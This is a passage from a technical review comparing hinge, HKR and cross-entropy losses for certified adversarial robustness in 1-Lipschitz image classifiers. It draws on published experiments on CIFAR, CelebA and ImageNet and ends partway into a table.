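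A Lipschitz limit thus has little effect on ordinary generalisation if the loss does not depend on the scale that the limit imposes. However, both settings use forms of cross-entropy, and the comparison is of test results, not the gap between training and test results. Neither this experiment nor the one on temperature includes a margin-based loss such as hinge or HKR.

### Large margins on random labels

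Béthune and colleagues compared HKR and cross-entropy in a test of how much a 1-Lipschitz network can memorise. They replaced all the CIFAR-100 labels with random ones and trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons for 250 epochs.

| | Cross-entropy, τ = 256 | HKR, α = 256, m = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Robust training accuracy, ε = 36/255 | 38.2% | 91% |
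| Robust training accuracy, ε = 72/255 | 2.1% | 19% |
| Validation accuracy | 1% | 1% |
| Robust validation accuracy | 0% | 0% |

On random labels, only about 9% of HKR's training examples fell short of a radius of 36/255, yet its test error was 99%. A large training margin therefore can't be treated as evidence of learning. Any valid margin bound that depends on the network, the images and the margins, but not on whether the labels are meaningful, must allow a gap of about 90 points here. The result doesn't show that larger margins are worthless when the labels are meaningful, because no method could beat the 1% accuracy of guessing among 100 classes when the labels are random.

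Béthune and colleagues explain the result geometrically. The robust radius around a training image can be up to half the distance to the nearest image with a different label, and photographs are far apart. The network can therefore learn a boundary close to that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has wide margins whatever the labels are.

More and colleagues prove a related result for the squared loss. If σ² is the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid because the labels are noisy, the gap between test and training loss under attacks of size ρ is at least

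σ² - (√(training loss without attack) + Lρ)².

For coin-flip labels of +1 and -1, σ² = 1. If a 1-Lipschitz function fits them exactly, its generalisation gap at ρ = 36/255 is at least 0.98. A smaller Lipschitz constant L raises this lower bound, because it keeps the training loss under attack low while the test loss cannot fall below σ². Limiting L also does little to prevent memorisation, because the constant needed to fit n noisy examples with d input values grows only like n^(1/d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 input values, that is a factor of 1.004.

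The experiment is a poorly matched comparison of the two losses. HKR's target was numerically equal to the smaller test radius, whereas cross-entropy had no offset and an extreme temperature. At τ = 256 with 100 classes, a score margin of 0.036 already brings cross-entropy below 0.01, but certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of at least 0.2. Although the exact minimiser at high τ nearly maximises the smallest certified radius, the gradients probably became too small for training to reach it. A lower τ or an offset might have removed much of the difference between 38.2% and 91%, but Béthune and colleagues report no run with either change.

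### The gap on real labels

Prach and Lampert found that offset cross-entropy can also produce large training margins that don't carry over to new images. They trained a 1-Lipschitz fully connected network for 3,000 epochs without augmentation, using an offset of √2, the score margin that certifies a radius of 1. The network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at that radius, which is about seven times the usual 36/255, but its test results were much worse at every radius. Even with augmentation and a smaller offset, a convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 93% on the training images and 62% on the test images at a radius of 36/255.

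They attribute the gap mainly to a shortage of data. Doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while extra training time on the same data helped less and less. Their theoretical argument applies to every loss. In their construction, each input has large features, each +1 or -1, that determine the label through an arbitrary rule, and one tiny feature whose sign equals the label. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule.

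For 50,000 training examples, the construction has 22 large features and therefore about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and any learning algorithm can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule.

CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The components after the first 512 hold about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% test accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9% of the training images. The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance. On these, without augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network certified 97% of the training images, but an ordinary network reached only 43%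 test accuracy. A loss that requires large margins pushes the network towards directions in which the images differ a lot, and on CIFAR-10 networks that use only the highest-variance directions generalise badly.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, 2023) reports that leading Lipschitz-based methods at the time tended more towards underfitting than overfitting. This is compatible with Prach and Lampert's finding, since their networks needed very long training to overfit so thoroughly, and most certified networks train for far fewer epochs.

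Additional data helps most in models that overfit most. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added between 1 and 10 million generated images to the training sets of four certified architectures, which mostly eliminated the generalisation gap and raised certified accuracy by up to 5.28 points. The problem returns in larger models. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes Lipschitz-constrained models with up to billions of parameters, in which further scaling raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, and adding generated images again fixed this. Differences of this size could easily hide or mimic an effect of the loss, so a fair comparison has to use the same data and the same amount of augmentation for both losses.

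### Robust overfitting in adversarial training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, further training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images while the error on attacked test images rises. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off.

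They measured robust error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and moves back inside the permitted range whenever it leaves it. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the lowest test error during training and the error at the end were:

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
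| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the best result came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their best results were worse. Changing the size of the network didn't prevent overfitting either, and no regularisation or augmentation method on its own clearly beat early stopping.

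The finding undermined several supposed improvements. TRADES, which uses a different training objective, had appeared far better than standard adversarial training because its published robust error of 43.4% came from an early checkpoint. Standard training stopped at its best point reached 43.2%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. A comparison of hinge loss with cross-entropy could go wrong in the same way if only one network is stopped early, since the stopping point alone changes robust error by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

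A method can also have a smaller gap and yet be less robust on new images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust generalisation gap as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. A method with 60% on the training set and 50% on the test set has a gap of 10 points, while a method with 80% and 55% has a gap of 25 points but higher test accuracy. Low temperatures reduced the gap in this unhelpful way in Béthune and colleagues' experiment.

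Theory supports the advice to stop early, at least for simple models. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) analyses adversarial training with convex losses when several connected machines share the work. Its bound on the generalisation error grows with the number of training steps and the strength of the attack, and its logistic regression experiments show the same trends. In a linear model, both hinge loss and cross-entropy are convex in the weights, so convexity alone doesn't distinguish them.

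The margin bound also has a robust counterpart. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, start from a result by Xiao and colleagues in which both error rates are measured under the strongest attack of Euclidean size ε. The robust test error is at most the share of training examples whose worst-case score margin is below m, plus a complexity term proportional to

(R + ε) × (product of the layers' largest singular values) / (m√n),

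where R is the greatest length of an input. Further factors depend on the network's depth, width and weight norms.

The proof adds random noise to the weights. If the noise rarely changes any score by more than m/4, an example with a score margin of m keeps its prediction. Larger margins tolerate more noise, so the training data need not determine the weights as precisely, which reduces the complexity term.

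Compared with the corresponding bound for clean accuracy, the complexity term changes only from R to R + ε, an increase of about 0.5% for images of length 30 and ε = 36/255. The extra term therefore explains almost none of why robust accuracy generalises so much worse. Jin and colleagues refine the bound by allowing the noise in different weights to be correlated, and they derive a penalty that discourages such correlations during adversarial training. They report better robustness when they add the penalty to standard adversarial training and to several existing variants. The "robust margin loss" in their theorems only counts examples whose margin is below the target. The network is not trained on this loss, and the theorems hold whether the training loss is hinge or cross-entropy.

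## Controlled comparisons in 1-Lipschitz networks

The generalisation bounds take a network's score margins as given. To test whether hinge loss or HKR produces larger input margins than cross-entropy, researchers have to train the same 1-Lipschitz architecture with each loss and compare the results. Early experiments of this kind, from 2021 and 2022, used fairly small networks, and most changed other things besides the loss.

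### Detecting eyeglasses with three losses

Serrurier and colleagues ran a controlled comparison when they introduced HKR. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class task, detecting eyeglasses in CelebA's celebrity portraits. For each task they trained three GroupSort networks with orthogonal weights and identical layers, one with hinge loss, one with cross-entropy and one with HKR. They also trained two ReLU networks of the same size, one with orthogonal weights and cross-entropy, and the other with adversarial training and no Lipschitz constraint.

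On CelebA, both margin-based losses had a target of m = 1, and HKR had α = 50 in the original formula. The training set held 16,914 images of 128 by 128 pixels, 38% of them with glasses. The evaluation used three attacks on 500 test images, all limited by Euclidean distance. The fast gradient method takes a single step along the gradient, PGD takes many, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 5 spread evenly over one of these images changes each value by about 6/255.

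| Attack | Size | Hinge | Cross-entropy | HKR | Adversarial training, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.2% | 94.5% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Fast gradient | 2 | 86.8% | 81.4% | 87.4% | 90.5% |
| PGD | 2 | 88.7% | 84.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 88.6% | 32.1% |
| Fast gradient | 5 | 37.7% | 43.9% | 64.0% | 83.0% |
| PGD | 5 | 34.9% | 48.0% | 69.8% | 61.4% |
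| Carlini-Wagner | 5 | 29.5% | 32.8% | 56.4% | 13.2% |

Of the three constrained networks, the one trained with hinge loss had the best clean accuracy, and it beat cross-entropy under every attack of size 2. At size 5 it did worse than cross-entropy under every attack, by 13 points under PGD. With 500 images, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so the PGD gap is real, but the Carlini-Wagner gap of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance.

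The order at size 5 is consistent with the slopes of the losses. With m = 1, hinge loss is flat once an example's certified radius reaches 1, a fifth of the attack size, while cross-entropy and HKR continue to decrease as the radius grows. The result therefore applies to hinge loss with m = 1. A hinge network trained with m = 5 might have been much more robust at size 5, but the CelebA comparison did not include one.

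PGD should be at least as strong an attack as a single gradient step, yet the cross-entropy and HKR networks both did better under PGD than under the fast gradient method, at both sizes. PGD was probably run with poor settings, so the often-quoted 69.8% for HKR is probably too high. The lowest figure from any of the three attacks is a safer guide. At size 5, those figures are 56.4% for HKR, 32.8% for cross-entropy and 29.5% for hinge loss, so HKR is still far ahead and the other two are close.

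Serrurier and colleagues also observe that HKR's accuracy hardly depends on the attack, as expected if the gradient points at the nearest boundary point. Its three results support this at size 2, where they lie within 1.3 points of each other, but at size 5 they are 13 points apart.

HKR's lead over cross-entropy may depend a good deal on the settings. Serrurier and colleagues don't report tuning the temperature, so they presumably used cross-entropy with the default τ = 1. They also fixed m and α, and they give one result per method, with no spread over repeated runs.

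The Lipschitz constant was not strictly the same for all the losses either. Each convolution's weights were divided by an estimate of how often the layer reuses each input value, averaged over the image. For a 3 by 3 filter, this divisor is 2.75 on an 8 by 8 grid and 2.5 on a 4 by 4 grid, but a guaranteed bound needs 3. The CelebA network has three convolutions at each of these sizes, so these layers alone could in principle raise its true constant to about 2.2. The attack results are still valid, but a larger constant allows higher scores, which HKR rewards on every example.

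The architecture mattered at least as much as the loss. The cross-entropy network with orthogonal weights failed to converge on CelebA when it used ReLU and max pooling instead of sorting and norm-preserving pooling.

### The ten-class tasks

Serrurier and colleagues report that networks trained with HKR were more robust than those trained with cross-entropy, or with hinge loss at the same margin m, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy still did well on both datasets, but its disadvantage was larger in the deeper network used for CelebA.

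Using the same m for the HKR and hinge losses is less fair than it looks with ten classes. With the one-versus-all HKR loss, an example that meets all the targets at m = 1 has a certified radius of at least 1. The hinge networks followed an earlier design by Qiyang Li and colleagues, who applied the target to the score margin and the Lipschitz limit to the whole vector of scores. In that design, m = 1 certifies a radius of only 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the hinge networks copied both features, HKR's target radius was about 40% larger.

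The way a loss handles multiple classes can affect results more than the choice of loss. Serrurier et al. (2022) trained networks on Fashion-MNIST with two versions of HKR. The one-versus-all version reached a clean accuracy of 72.2%. A new version, which uses a softmax to focus on the rival classes with the highest scores, reached 88.6%, about the same as an unconstrained network. They concede that the new version is less robust, but don't report by how much. The softmax also adds a temperature parameter, which they set to 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 200 for ImageNet.

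### Tuning every loss

When each loss is tested at only one setting, a better result could come from the loss itself or from how that setting balances accuracy against robustness. Béthune and colleagues therefore trained a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network on CIFAR-10 many times, varying τ for cross-entropy, m for hinge loss and α for HKR. They adjusted the learning rate along with the loss, since doubling τ also doubles the gradients of badly misclassified examples. For each run they plotted clean accuracy against certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

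Tuning any of the three losses moved the network along a front where higher certified accuracy came with lower clean accuracy. At the end with the highest clean accuracy, a network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2%. Béthune and colleagues describe a single front for the architecture and do not rank the losses along it. They don't report how closely the results for the three losses coincide, so the experiment doesn't rule out a difference of a few percentage points between well-tuned losses. They state a preference for margin-based losses on theoretical grounds, such as the existence of minimisers.

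The search was also uneven. HKR has two parameters, but for the main plot they varied only α and kept m at 20, with pixel values running from 0 to 256. Under their convention, a score margin of 20 certifies a radius of 10 on that scale, but they tested at a radius of 36. The pixel scale also affects cross-entropy, because the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network can spread 256 times as far on inputs 256 times as large. Setting τ = 1 on this scale is therefore equivalent to setting τ = 256 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a "default temperature" is hard to interpret unless the paper also states the range of its inputs.

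Their dataset-size experiment, which used pixel values from 0 to 1, also gives exact figures for the effect of temperature on robustness. These are the results with the full CIFAR-10 training set, with PGD as the attack:

| τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Attacked, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Attacked, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
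| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 53.5% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 43.4% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 36.9% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

The best temperature τ for certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, from 2 at 36/255 to 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255. Choosing τ at one radius and comparing losses at another will therefore understate the certified accuracy that cross-entropy can reach.

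Lowering τ from 8 to 1 raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by almost 13 points, while accuracy under attack fell by about 4. The true robust accuracy lies between 30.8% and 52.5% at τ = 8, and between 43.3% and 48.2% at τ = 1, so the table doesn't show which network is more robust. It does show that the lower temperature made the certificate much tighter. At τ = 0.25, the gap between the two bounds is only 2.5 points. When a margin-based loss beats cross-entropy on certified accuracy alone, a tighter certificate may also be the reason.

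A badly chosen temperature can also reduce both accuracy and robustness. At 36/255, τ = 1 gives lower clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack than τ = 2. A poor τ could therefore partly explain why HKR beats cross-entropy on CelebA, both on clean images and under attack, although nobody has shown that tuning τ would close a gap of more than 20 points.

On Fashion-MNIST, Béthune and colleagues checked whether a network's position on the front depends on anything besides the temperature τ. They trained 12 networks with a fixed τ for 200 epochs, then gradually doubled or halved it over another 200. Networks that ended at the same τ reached nearly the same point on the front. For example, two networks that ended at τ = 2, one starting from τ = 1 and the other from τ = 4, reached validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2% and gave the same prediction on 93.5% of the validation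 images. Widening the network moved the whole front towards higher accuracy and larger certificates. Béthune and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison of two methods has to compare their fronts rather than single runs with fixed parameters.

### A hinge loss that stops too early

One family of 1-Lipschitz networks offers a better-controlled test of hinge loss against cross-entropy, for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. In an ℓ∞-distance network, every neuron stores a vector w and a number b and computes

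u(x) = the largest |x_i - w_i|, plus b.

If no input value changes by more than ε, each neuron's output changes by at most ε. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz, with distance measured as the largest change to any single value, and half the gap between the top two class scores is a certified radius. The first version of these networks, trained with hinge loss, had a certified accuracy of 33.30% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

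In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) showed that the architecture can represent a robust solution on the training images, but that training failed to find it. They constructed a two-layer network with one hidden neuron per training image. Each hidden neuron measures the distance to its image, and each output is the negative of the distance to the nearest image of its class. If images of different classes always differ by at least 2r in some pixel value, this network certifies the whole training set at radius r. For CIFAR-10, r is about 27/255, more than three times the test radius.

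The failure comes from an approximation used to make training possible. The exact neuron passes a gradient only to the input with the largest difference, so if its inputs come from a layer of 5,120 neurons, 5,119 of them receive none. The original method replaced the maximum with the p-norm, (Σ|x_i - w_i|^p)^(1/p), and raised p from 8 to 1,000 during training. At finite p the neuron is no longer 1-Lipschitz. Its constant can be as large as d^(1/p), where d is the number of inputs, and the constants multiply from layer to layer. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the bound on the whole network's constant is about 568. Zhang and colleagues set p back to 8 in trained networks, attacked them, and measured local slopes averaging more than 120.

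With hinge loss, this does lasting damage. Early in training, the network can meet the target by amplifying small differences between images. Their baseline used a target score margin of 80/255, which guarantees a radius of at most a third of 1/255 when the Lipschitz constant is 120 or more. The hinge loss is already zero at that margin, so it provides no gradient to increase it. As p rises, the Lipschitz constant falls and the score margins collapse, but by then the gradients are too sparse to restore them. At the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images met the target, and even 4,000 epochs left the share below 2.5%.

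When almost every example is below the target margin, hinge loss reduces to the plain transport objective, which produces weak classifiers. A smaller target did not help, because the network reached it even sooner. Certified accuracy then fell on both the training and test images.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy combines two losses:

λ × cross-entropy(s × scores) + min(1, max(0, 1 - score margin/m)).

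Cross-entropy keeps increasing an example's margin after the margin has passed its target, which helps while p is small. The learned factor s acts as the temperature. The second term is the ramp loss that satisfies adversarial consistency. As p grows, the cross-entropy weight λ shrinks towards zero, so the ramp loss dominates when the network is nearly 1-Lipschitz and a score margin again corresponds to a distance.

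They also tested the ingredients separately, tuning the parameters of each loss for certified accuracy at 8/255:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Offset cross-entropy | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy plus ramp, fixed λ | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy plus ramp, shrinking λ | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| Ramp alone | 10.0% | 10.0% |

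Plain hinge loss and plain cross-entropy perform equally well. The rise from 33.30% to 40.06% comes from combining a loss whose gradient never reaches zero with one that concentrates on examples near the target margin. In the last row, training never got beyond guessing among ten classes, because a new network misclassifies most examples and the flat part of the ramp loss gives them no gradient.

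Part of the gain in certified accuracy comes from a tighter certificate, since accuracy under PGD rose only about two thirds as much, from 37.46% to 41.84%. However, the PGD attack used only 20 steps on the earlier network and 100 on the new one. The hinge result is identical to the one in the first paper, which used some extra training tricks, so that row may not be exactly comparable to the others.

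The new loss improved certified accuracy more at larger radii, by about 3 points at 2/255 and from 19.28% to 29.04% at 16/255. These results are strong evidence against using hinge loss alone while the Lipschitz constant changes during training. We can infer much less from them about networks with orthogonal weights, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 from the first step.

### Explanations from HKR-trained networks

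Supporters of HKR credit it with interpretable gradients as well as accuracy and robustness. A saliency map colours each pixel by the size of the gradient of the network's score with respect to that pixel. In ordinary networks these maps tend to look like noise. With an exact HKR minimiser, following the gradient moves an image towards its transport partner, so it should turn the image into something like an example of the other class.

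The only comparison that kept the Lipschitz constraint fixed is visual. Serrurier and colleagues used an attack to push CelebA portraits just across each network's decision boundary. The changes were visible but hard to interpret for the hinge and cross-entropy networks, while for the HKR network they clustered around the eyes and the top of the nose, where glasses sit. This suggests that the loss matters, but the evidence is a few images without a quantitative score. The HKR network was also the most robust, so the attack had to change its images more, which makes any structure easier to see.

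Serrurier and colleagues (2022) evaluate saliency maps on measures including fidelity and alignment. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance a map assigns to a group of pixels and the drop in the network's score when noise replaces them. Alignment compares the maps with the parts of ImageNet photographs that people marked as important, and scales the result by how well people agree with each other.

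| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Alignment with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50, HKR | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Larger 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50, HKR | 70.0% | 0.57 |

On ImageNet, the HKR network's saliency maps had a fidelity of 0.240, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary network's. The difference was small on cat-versus-dog classification (0.091 versus 0.080).

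These are large effects for ImageNet, but the ordinary networks differ from the HKR networks in their loss, Lipschitz constraint, activation function and normalisation layers. The comparison doesn't include a 1-Lipschitz network trained with cross-entropy, so it can't separate the effect of the HKR loss from that of the constraint. That control would be especially informative at low τ, where cross-entropy approaches the same transport objective and, if the theory is right, should give similar gradients.

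Two further results conflict on whether robustness alone is enough. Adversarial training did not improve ResNet-50's alignment with people. But in a test on images made of two blocks, one with a digit and one with a meaningless pattern, adversarially trained networks did as well as HKR networks, without a hard Lipschitz constraint or the HKR loss. For both methods, fewer than 1% of the most important 5% of pixels fell in the meaningless block, compared with 42.5% for ordinary training.

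In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024), a co-author of the 2022 paper, presents the human-aligned explanations as a benefit of restricting the network to 1-Lipschitz functions and links them to robustness. However, the thesis also reports user tests in which saliency maps and similar methods helped people spot biases in simple settings but were of little use for understanding a model in complex ones.

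## Ablations and benchmark results from certified training

The Lipschitz networks that lead the usual certified benchmarks are trained with modified forms of cross-entropy, not plain hinge loss or HKR. But most of the modifications add a margin target, so these networks are poor evidence for standard cross-entropy.

### Putting a margin target into cross-entropy

Brau and colleagues derive hinge loss directly from certified accuracy. A correctly classified example has a certified radius above ε if its score margin exceeds √2 Lε, which suggests the loss

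max(0, √2 Lε - score margin).

For a 1-Lipschitz network and the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, the target score margin is about 0.2. The average loss is zero only if every training example reaches the radius. A nonzero average is a loose guide to certified accuracy, because an example with a score margin of 0.19 misses the radius but has a loss of only 0.01.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training uses a smooth version of this loss. It subtracts m = √2 Lε from the true class's score and then applies ordinary cross-entropy. In 2022 Prach and Lampert added a temperature. With f_y for the true class's score and f_j for the others, the resulting offset cross-entropy is

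(1/τ) log(1 + Σ e^(τ(f_j - f_y + m))), summed over the other classes j.

Suppose the true class scores 0.5 and its only rival 0.3. The score margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of about 36/255. At τ = 10 and with no offset, the loss is 0.013 and its slope with respect to the score margin is -0.12, so the example has little influence on training. An offset of 0.4, the target for a radius of 72/255, lowers the true class's score to 0.1, below its rival's, as if the example were misclassified. The loss rises to 0.213, with a slope of -0.88. Hinge loss with m = 0.4 gives similar values, 0.2 and -1.

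As τ grows, offset cross-entropy converges to hinge loss with target m for any number of classes, which explains their similarity. At τ = 1, the offset of 0.4 only changes the slope from -0.45 to -0.55. An offset therefore has a strong effect only if it is large compared with 1/τ.

Including L in the offset also removes the incentive to inflate the scores of examples that miss the target radius. If a network has L = 30 and an example has a score margin of 6, the offset for ε = 0.25 is 10.6, so the example falls short by 4.6. Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies L by ten, and the shortfall becomes 46. To reduce the loss, training has to raise the score margin relative to L.

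Two later methods change how the target enters the loss. GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the highest rival score plus √2 Lε, and applies plain cross-entropy to the enlarged set of classes. An example is certified at ε exactly when the artificial class does not win. EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each rival its own offset m_j:

-log(e^(f_y) / (e^(f_y) + Σ e^(f_j + m_j))).

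The offsets depend on the example and change during training. According to Brau and colleagues, EMMA enforces the large radius against the competing class that is close, rather than uniformly against every class.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, put the certified radius itself into the loss. Their networks have no fixed Lipschitz limit. For each rival j they compute an upper bound L_yj on how fast the gap between the two scores can change, which gives the certified radius

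R = the smallest (f_y - f_j)/L_yj over all rivals j.

The training loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty that decreases as R grows and applies only to correctly classified examples. To make R differentiable, a smooth lower bound replaces the minimum. The bound falls below the minimum by at most log(K - 1)/t, where K is the number of classes and t is a smoothing parameter. With ten classes, t must be about 220 to keep this error below 0.01.

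The method needs a tight bound on L_yj, because a loose one makes training suppress the network's slopes more than necessary. Fazlyab and colleagues split each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. ReLU, for example, is x/2 + |x|/2. For the function x - ReLU(x), adding the Lipschitz constants of the two terms gives a bound of 2. After the split, the linear parts combine to x/2, which has a constant of 1/2, as does the remainder, so the bound is 1, the exact value. They prove that their bound is never looser than the product of the layers' constants, and report competitive improvements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs. Because they introduce the loss and the bound together, the improvement can't be credited to the loss alone.

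### Certificate regularisation and logit annealing

Singla and colleagues (2022) argued that cross-entropy does not increase margins enough in Lipschitz networks. Their certificate regularisation subtracts a reward for the score margin M:

cross-entropy - γ max(M, 0).

Like the HKR loss, the certificate regularisation loss decreases as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. But it gives extra weight to examples that are already correct, while HKR does so for examples below its target margin.

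Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, propose the opposite. Their logit annealing loss is

-T (1 - p)^β log p,

where p is the true class's probability after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all the scores by T. In the notation used here, T is 1/τ. The factor (1 - p)^β, borrowed from the focal loss used in object detection, reduces the loss on examples that already have large margins. Their default values are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With a single rival class, the slopes have these sizes:

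| Score margin | Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | With certificate regularisation, γ = 0.5 | Offset cross-entropy, ξ = 2, T = 0.75 | Logit annealing, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The slope of logit annealing is nearly constant at small margins and almost zero at a margin of 2, so the loss resembles a hinge loss with a rounded corner. Although its formula is a modified cross-entropy, it affects training more like a margin-based loss than plain cross-entropy does.

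Lai and colleagues make three objections to certificate regularisation. The first is that its gradient jumps when an example becomes correct, as the table shows between -0.1 and 0.1. This could destabilise training, although hinge loss has a jump too. The second is that the gradient tends to infinity as p approaches 1, so that confident examples dominate a batch. The derivative with respect to p does tend to infinity, but the weights receive their gradient through the scores, where the extra slope is only γ. Confident examples therefore continue to affect the weights, but by a bounded amount. The third objection is that the term trades clean accuracy for margin, and their own experiments give this mixed support.

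### The capacity theorem

The argument for annealing is that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity, so it can't give every example a large margin and should not spend capacity on examples that already have one. Lai and colleagues support this by rearranging the classical margin bound into a floor under the ramp loss with target m. With probability at least 1 - δ,

average ramp loss on the training set ≥ test error - 2 × complexity - 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

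The complexity is at most L/m times the average length of the inputs, so a small L keeps it low and raises the floor. They also show that the reward in certificate regularisation equals 1 minus the ramp loss if m is the largest margin in the training set and γ = 1/m. The same floor therefore limits the size of the reward.

The theorem supports the argument only weakly. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. For L = 1 and m = 0.2, the bound on the complexity is then 150, so the guaranteed floor on the ramp loss is below -299, even though the ramp loss can't be negative. Even if the complexity were zero, a network with a test error of 20% would need an average ramp loss of only about 0.2, which it could have with 80% of the training examples at full margin.

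Lai and colleagues found no training example with a score margin above 2, even when they increased γ. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied more with certificate regularisation than with annealing (variance 0.100 against 0.080), which fits the idea that certificate regularisation favours examples that are already safe. The margin limit that Lai and colleagues saw in ordinary training may not be a limit of capacity, though. After 3,000 epochs, Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network gave almost every CIFAR-10 training image a score margin above 1.4.

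### What the ablations show

For a direct comparison with cross-entropy, Lai and colleagues trained LipConvNet, a small standard architecture, with ten convolutional layers and only the loss changed:

| Dataset | Loss | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
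| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Certified accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Lai and colleagues conclude that the loss helps more on larger datasets. That holds for clean accuracy and for the smallest radius, but at the two larger radii the biggest gains are on CIFAR-10.

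The comparison doesn't isolate annealing, because the new loss also has an offset and a temperature. The missing control is β = 0, which would leave offset cross-entropy. Raising β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by at most 0.24 points and lowered it at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the offset and the temperature. The tuning was uneven too. They chose the new loss's parameters on this architecture and CIFAR-100, after trying four temperatures, six offsets and four values of β, and describe no similar search for cross-entropy. (Through an oversight, the LipConvNet runs then used an offset of 2√2 instead of the chosen 2.)

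The gains are smaller when the baseline loss already rewards margins. The next table gives the changes in percentage points. The first two rows are averages over LipConvNets with different widths and types of orthogonal layer. The other rows cover BRONet, Lai and colleagues' architecture, in medium (M) and large (L) versions, and LiResNet, an earlier architecture by Hu and colleagues. The baseline loss for BRONet and LiResNet was presumably EMMA, which Lai and colleagues combined with logit annealing.

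| Change of loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
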